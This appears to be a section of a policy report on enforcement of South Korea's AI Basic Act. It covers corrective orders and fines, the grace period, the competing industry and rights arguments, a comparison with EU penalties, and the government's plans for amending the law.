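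The presidential council added more industrial projects in November. According to Kim Dong-won (김동원) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026), one task force will look for ways to secure more than a trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of a word). Another will test at least ten combinations of Korean AI models and Korean AI chips. The government is also connecting data from 848 public bodies, mainly so that other public bodies can find and use it, so companies may benefit only indirectly.

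### Orders before fines

The ministry can investigate when it suspects that a company has broken the rules on labelling, high-performance AI or high-impact AI, or when somebody reports a breach. It can demand documents and send officials to inspect records at the company's premises. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can impose one in three situations:

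- a company does not tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI
- a foreign company large enough to need a representative in Korea does not appoint one
- a company disobeys an order to stop or correct a breach

The ministry therefore can't fine a company for leaving labels off its images, or for selling high-impact hiring software without a risk management plan, until it has ordered the company to fix the problem. For a large company, withdrawing or redesigning a popular product could cost far more than 30 million won. This makes the order the ministry's stronger power, but a company willing to put up with the bad publicity might find it cheaper to disobey and pay the fine.

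The ministry is not yet imposing even these fines. *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026) notes that the Act took effect with a one-year grace period. The ministry has described this as a minimum, so fines could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. It has also said that until then it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. By early December 2026, it was not known to have investigated or fined anyone under the Act. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the ministry had promised little enforcement during this period.

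The grace period limits what the ministry can do, but it does not apply to the courts. Edaily's *AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다* (2026) reported a warning that companies should worry less about the fine than about damages, especially if Korea makes it easier for many victims to sue together. If a loan model wrongly rejected 50,000 people and a court awarded each 100,000 won, the damages would total 5 billion won, more than 160 times the maximum fine.

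Winning such a case could be hard, though, because the Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. They would have to rely on other laws and show that the AI system caused their loss. Kang Ji-won (강지원), a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the lack of procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating victims when an AI system acting by itself causes an accident, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

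### Industry's case for delay

In a March 2025 report for the Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market institute, the economist Jeon Su-bong (전수봉) found that companies welcomed the Act's clearer legal standards and hoped for more government support. They also feared that the vague definition of high-impact AI would extend the Act's duties too widely.

At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, argued that the government should apply the rules gradually and use the decree to define clearly whom they cover. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (2025) reported a call for a two- to three-year grace period and objections to the ministry's investigative powers.

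Industry argues that a company unsure whether a duty applies has to pay for legal advice, take precautions it may not need, or postpone a product. Korean companies would face these burdens first because they sell mostly at home and the ministry can easily enforce the rules against them. A foreign rival could launch elsewhere and enter Korea once the rules are clearer.

There is some evidence that companies were still confused eight months after the Act took effect, despite detailed guidelines. ETNews's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties. But 461 is a modest number for a law that reaches so many companies, and ZDNet Korea reported in March that weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level. Some companies may have found their answers, while others may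 have stopped worrying because fines were a long way off.

The government can reply that the Act also covers foreign companies, that few systems currently count as high-impact and that most breaches lead first to an order. Industry also got much of the delay it wanted. If fines start in January 2027, they will come almost two years after the hearing, but only one year after the Act took effect.

A longer grace period would help only if the ministry used it to clarify the rules. Companies must comply with the law even while the ministry isn't issuing fines, so a careful startup still has to pay for legal advice. A clear guideline on labelling edited video would probably save it more money than another year without fines.

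### The case for stronger protection

Critics concerned with human rights think the government has already given industry too much. Sangeun Lee reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025) that when the government published the draft decree in November 2025, some said it would leave AI "effectively unregulated", while others said it would harm competitiveness. The rights-based critics objected to the decree's narrow scope, its neglect of human rights risks and the delay in penalties.

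The maximum fine of 30 million won supports their argument because it is negligible for a large company. A company that expects to receive an order before any fine also has little financial reason to fix a problem early. Waiting also harms the public, because the end of the grace period won't undo the harm to someone whom an AI system wrongly denied a benefit in 2026.

One answer is that other laws also apply. Data protection law has penalties that rise with a company's turnover, and consumer or anti-discrimination rules may cover some of the same harms. Early fines could also punish companies for misreading rules that the ministry was still explaining. These are reasonable grounds for leniency over labels, where many companies are unsure what to do. They are weaker when a company knows that its system is harming people and carries on, though the ministry can still investigate the most serious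 of those cases.

Larger fines would do little for a job applicant rejected because of a CV-scoring tool, since under the ministry's reading the employer has no duty in such a case. The Assembly would have to create that duty before setting the penalty for breaching it.

### Bans and fines in the EU

Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned some uses of AI outright, including most systems that infer workers' or pupils' emotions, and social scoring, in which people suffer unjustified or unrelated disadvantages because of ratings of their behaviour. Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't ban an employer from using AI to judge from workers' faces whether they are bored, and its high-impact duties probably wouldn't apply either. Data protection or labour law might still stop the employer.

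The difference in fines is even larger. In the EU, a company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million for a banned practice in the EU, compared with roughly €17,000 for disobeying an order in Korea.

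For small companies, the EU's maximum fine can be as low as Korea's. The EU applies the lower of its two limits to them, so a startup with a turnover of €500,000 would risk at most €15,000 for breaking most of the rules, slightly less than Korea's maximum. A fine at Korea's flat limit is trivial for the largest companies but can be a serious expense for a new one. If lawmakers raise the limit, linking it to turnover would put pressure on large companies without adding much to the risk for startups.

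Korea may also start enforcing some rules earlier than the EU. Lee Kwang-wook reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. If Korea's grace period ends in January 2027, the ministry could fine the vendor of a fully automated hiring tool for disobeying an order about ten months before the EU's equivalent rules apply. This gives some support to *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026), which questions whether moving first will benefit Korea. But being early is less of a disadvantage when so few systems count as high-impact.

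According to one account from 2025, a single official was drafting Korea's AI rules, compared with 140 staff on the EU side. The figures may not be comparable, since EU staff also supervise AI models and coordinate national authorities, while outside experts can help a Korean ministry with drafting. Still, a shortage of staff could help explain why companies waited so long for details, and it would become a bigger problem once the ministry had to investigate complaints.

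### The study group and Ha's plan

In late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a 50-person study group to recommend changes. It has separate panels for academic and legal questions, industry, and civil society, so both groups of critics have a place in the process. An official told ZDNet Korea that where the panels sharply disagree, the working group drafting the amendments may write two versions of an article. This would make the choices clearer but leave the hardest ones to the ministry and then the Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue the reforms in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other government bodies.

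Ha Jung-woo, Han's co-author, is now the full-time vice-chair of the presidential council. On 6 November 2026 Ha chaired the council meeting that approved a framework for future AI laws. Under the framework, ministries should first try to solve a problem by amending the AI Basic Act, another existing law or the rules beneath them, and should propose a new law only when that isn't enough. Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to ETNews's *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026). These are Ha's views as an official, and there is no evidence that Han shares them.

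The council was responding to a surge in legislation. Kim reports that lawmakers and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 during the previous Assembly's four years. The figure overstates the amount of new AI regulation, since a bill can mention AI without regulating it. But if several ministries write their own definitions and labelling rules, a company could easily end up with conflicting duties.

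The council generally prefers amending existing laws to creating separate ones, but its framework makes two exceptions. The council wants to consider separate legislation for defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover. The framework also leaves room for a separate law on matters such as AI data centres, where the council thinks speed is important for industry. The council will check whether ministries follow the framework, but it can't stop Assembly members from proposing bills that depart from it. Cha Ji-ho's bill on AI in public services, for instance, would create a separate law.

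The framework favours clarifying companies' existing duties over adding new ones. It also promises fast legislation if AI misuse starts to endanger people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it. The first principle could conflict with the council's own plan to make the Act protect affected people. For example, requiring employers to tell applicants about a CV-scoring tool would make responsibilities clearer, but it would also add a new duty. The ministry will have to decide whether avoiding new duties or protecting affected people matters more.
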